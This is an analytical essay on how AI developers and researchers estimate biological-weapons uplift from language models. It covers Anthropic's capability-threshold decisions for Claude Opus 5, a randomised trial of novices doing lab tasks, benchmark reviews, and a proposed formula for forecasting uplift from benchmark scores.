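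Anthropic based its CB-1 decision for Claude Opus 5 partly on general capability. It wrote that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold. But Opus 5 is broadly more capable than models such as Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic already treated as having CB-1 capabilities, so Anthropic treated Opus 5 the same way.

The biological test results were consistent with this decision. Opus 5 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 47% for Opus 4.8 and 56% for Mythos 5. It scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It stayed below the level of concern only on a third kind of test.

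Inferring a hazard from general capability makes sense here because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If Opus 5 can't help much with weapons, Anthropic has guarded it unnecessarily and inconvenienced some biologists. If Anthropic had waited for proof, it might have released a dangerous model without safeguards.

Anthropic also compared overall capability to decide how much testing to do. It judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5, so it ran only automated biological tests and skipped both expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model) and uplift trials with people. This saves months of work, but a model with more biological capability than its general scores predict would get too little scrutiny, because the developer would skip the tests most likely to reveal the difference.

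For CB-2, neither the general score nor the automated biological tests clearly separated Opus 5 from Mythos 5. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 was less capable in this domain and did not reach CB-2. Its main evidence was the 24-hour protein design project, in which Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. The RNA design task hinted at the same weakness. When Anthropic gave both models reports on eight earlier attempts and a day to improve on them, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on every measure but one.

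This evidence is relevant because CB-2 concerns long, open-ended research and, as Anthropic itself argues, a short test with a clear answer may not show whether a model can manage such a project. But the protein project consisted of only three runs, and the two with Opus 5 used different effort settings. A habit of excessive checking may also be easy to correct. Anthropic asked the model to run the whole project alone, but a well-resourced team would have people who could notice that it was stuck and tell it to move on. Anthropic was right to look beyond the general score, but its findings only weakly support a lower estimate of risk.

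### From test scores to laboratory work

Even a perfect forecast of a model's virology score would not show how much the model helps someone in a laboratory. The best public evidence is the trial in Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on laboratory tasks relevant to both legitimate virology and misuse. Both groups could use the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

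Of the 77 participants with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with only the internet. One more success in the first group would have made the rates practically equal. Hong and colleagues also pooled the individual tasks, which many more people completed, and estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it, though a modest benefit is most likely.

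By the time of the trial, models already scored well above expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. A forecast of practical danger based on those scores would have predicted a much larger effect than the one observed. The gap may exist partly because the test gives the model a well-posed question with all the relevant details, while a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, recognise good advice and carry it out by hand.

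The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on completing the whole sequence. The approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates is 0.2 to 2.8. The models would have had to raise completion from 6.6% to about 22% for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Whether this is good enough depends on how large an effect would be alarming. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose setting that threshold in advance, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. They also want a 95% chance of detecting it, since missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. With a baseline of 6.6%, this takes about 53 people per group, fewer than Hong and colleagues had. By that standard, the trial's null result is evidence that the models of mid-2025 gave limited uplift.

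The novices' failure does not limit how much uplift newer models could provide. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have kept rising, agents can now take over much more of the planning and analysis, and people have had more practice at using models. How much any of this helps depends on why the novices failed. A model with better answers could help a lot if they mostly got bad advice or asked the wrong questions, but it would make little difference if they mostly lacked manual skill or time.

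Tests that rely more on writing have found more uplift. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for a difficult virology procedure as those using only the internet. AISI had the protocols' feasibility checked in a laboratory. This result is compatible with that of the randomised trial, because someone can write a workable plan without being able to carry it out. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, so the trial of 153 novices is not the only evidence about practical work.

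### What biological tests can rule out

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight developers had published about their biological tests by June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three most common benchmarks, all but the Virology Capabilities Test were already largely saturated.

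Ho and Berg argue that these benchmarks are much better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that can't answer basic questions about a hazard probably can't help much with it. A high score is ambiguous because the test leaves out much of the real work. Once every new model gets a high score, the benchmarks can no longer show that any of them is safe, and the developer has to either treat all its models as dangerous or find a harder test.

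Sceptics of the biological risk stress the need for manual skill, which people learn only by practice, and for access to a well-equipped laboratory. Question-and-answer tests hardly measure either. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, since virologists do not single it out as the main obstacle. They also note that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the tests are not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule the danger out.

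Laboratory trials were expected to help but not to settle the matter. A trial can overestimate uplift if the task is too easy or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It can underestimate uplift if participants have less time and motivation than a real attacker. Both problems apply to the trial of 153 novices, so it is unclear whether its estimate is too high or too low.

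Ho and Berg also found that many models had few or no hazard scores. At the time, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but outsiders did not know how it would do on Anthropic's uplift trial. For such models, outsiders have little besides the general score for estimating risk, even if those estimates are unreliable.

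### Separate predictors for each hazard

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to forecast uplift without repeating a trial for every model. They would take the uplift that past trials measured and fit it to the models' benchmark scores:

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ.

U is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a fitted weight. A developer could then estimate U for a new model from its benchmark scores, and run a trial with people only as an occasional check or when the estimate passed a threshold.

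The benchmarks would differ by hazard. For biology, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest graduate-level biology exams and a measure of how reliably a model follows instructions. For hacking, they suggest general coding tests and tests of exploit writing. This would avoid one weakness of a single general score, which gives mathematics the same weight in forecasting biological risk as in forecasting hacking risk. It might have helped with Opus 5 and Mythos 5, whose general scores were equal but whose success rates at writing Firefox exploits differed by 36 percentage points.

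There is not yet enough data to fit such a formula. Vaccaro and colleagues' own review of public trials contains only nine uplift ratios, all for biology and from several tasks. The one hacking study in the review has no published ratio. The measurements are also noisy. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.1 in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a later trial of the same kind gave 1.5 for the same model.

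Only one virology task in the review has ratios for models across a fairly wide range of general capability. The table lists these ratios with the models' ECI scores.

| Model | ECI | Uplift on the virology task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142.0 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.4 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 1.97 |

A straight line through the first two models predicts an uplift of about 4.3 for Opus 4.5, more than twice the actual figure. The prediction is poor partly because those two models' ECI scores differ by less than the uncertainty in either one. Three points are too few to tell whether uplift levels off as models improve or the trials were noisy. Adding benchmarks to the formula would make the problem worse, because a formula with three or more weights could fit three models perfectly whether or not the benchmarks actually predict uplift.

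The ratio is also hard to use for the most worrying tasks. If nobody in the group without the model succeeds, U is infinite, and no weighted sum of benchmark scores can equal it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as a warning sign in its own right, because the model has let people do something they could not do before. But an infinite ratio can also occur by chance in a small trial of a difficult task. In the trial of 153 novices, only five people without a model completed the core sequence.

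More trials would reduce these problems, and a formula with separate predictors might then do better than the general score. Developers would still have to test for hazards, because they can't forecast hacking uplift from a model's exploit-writing score without first measuring how well the model writes exploits.
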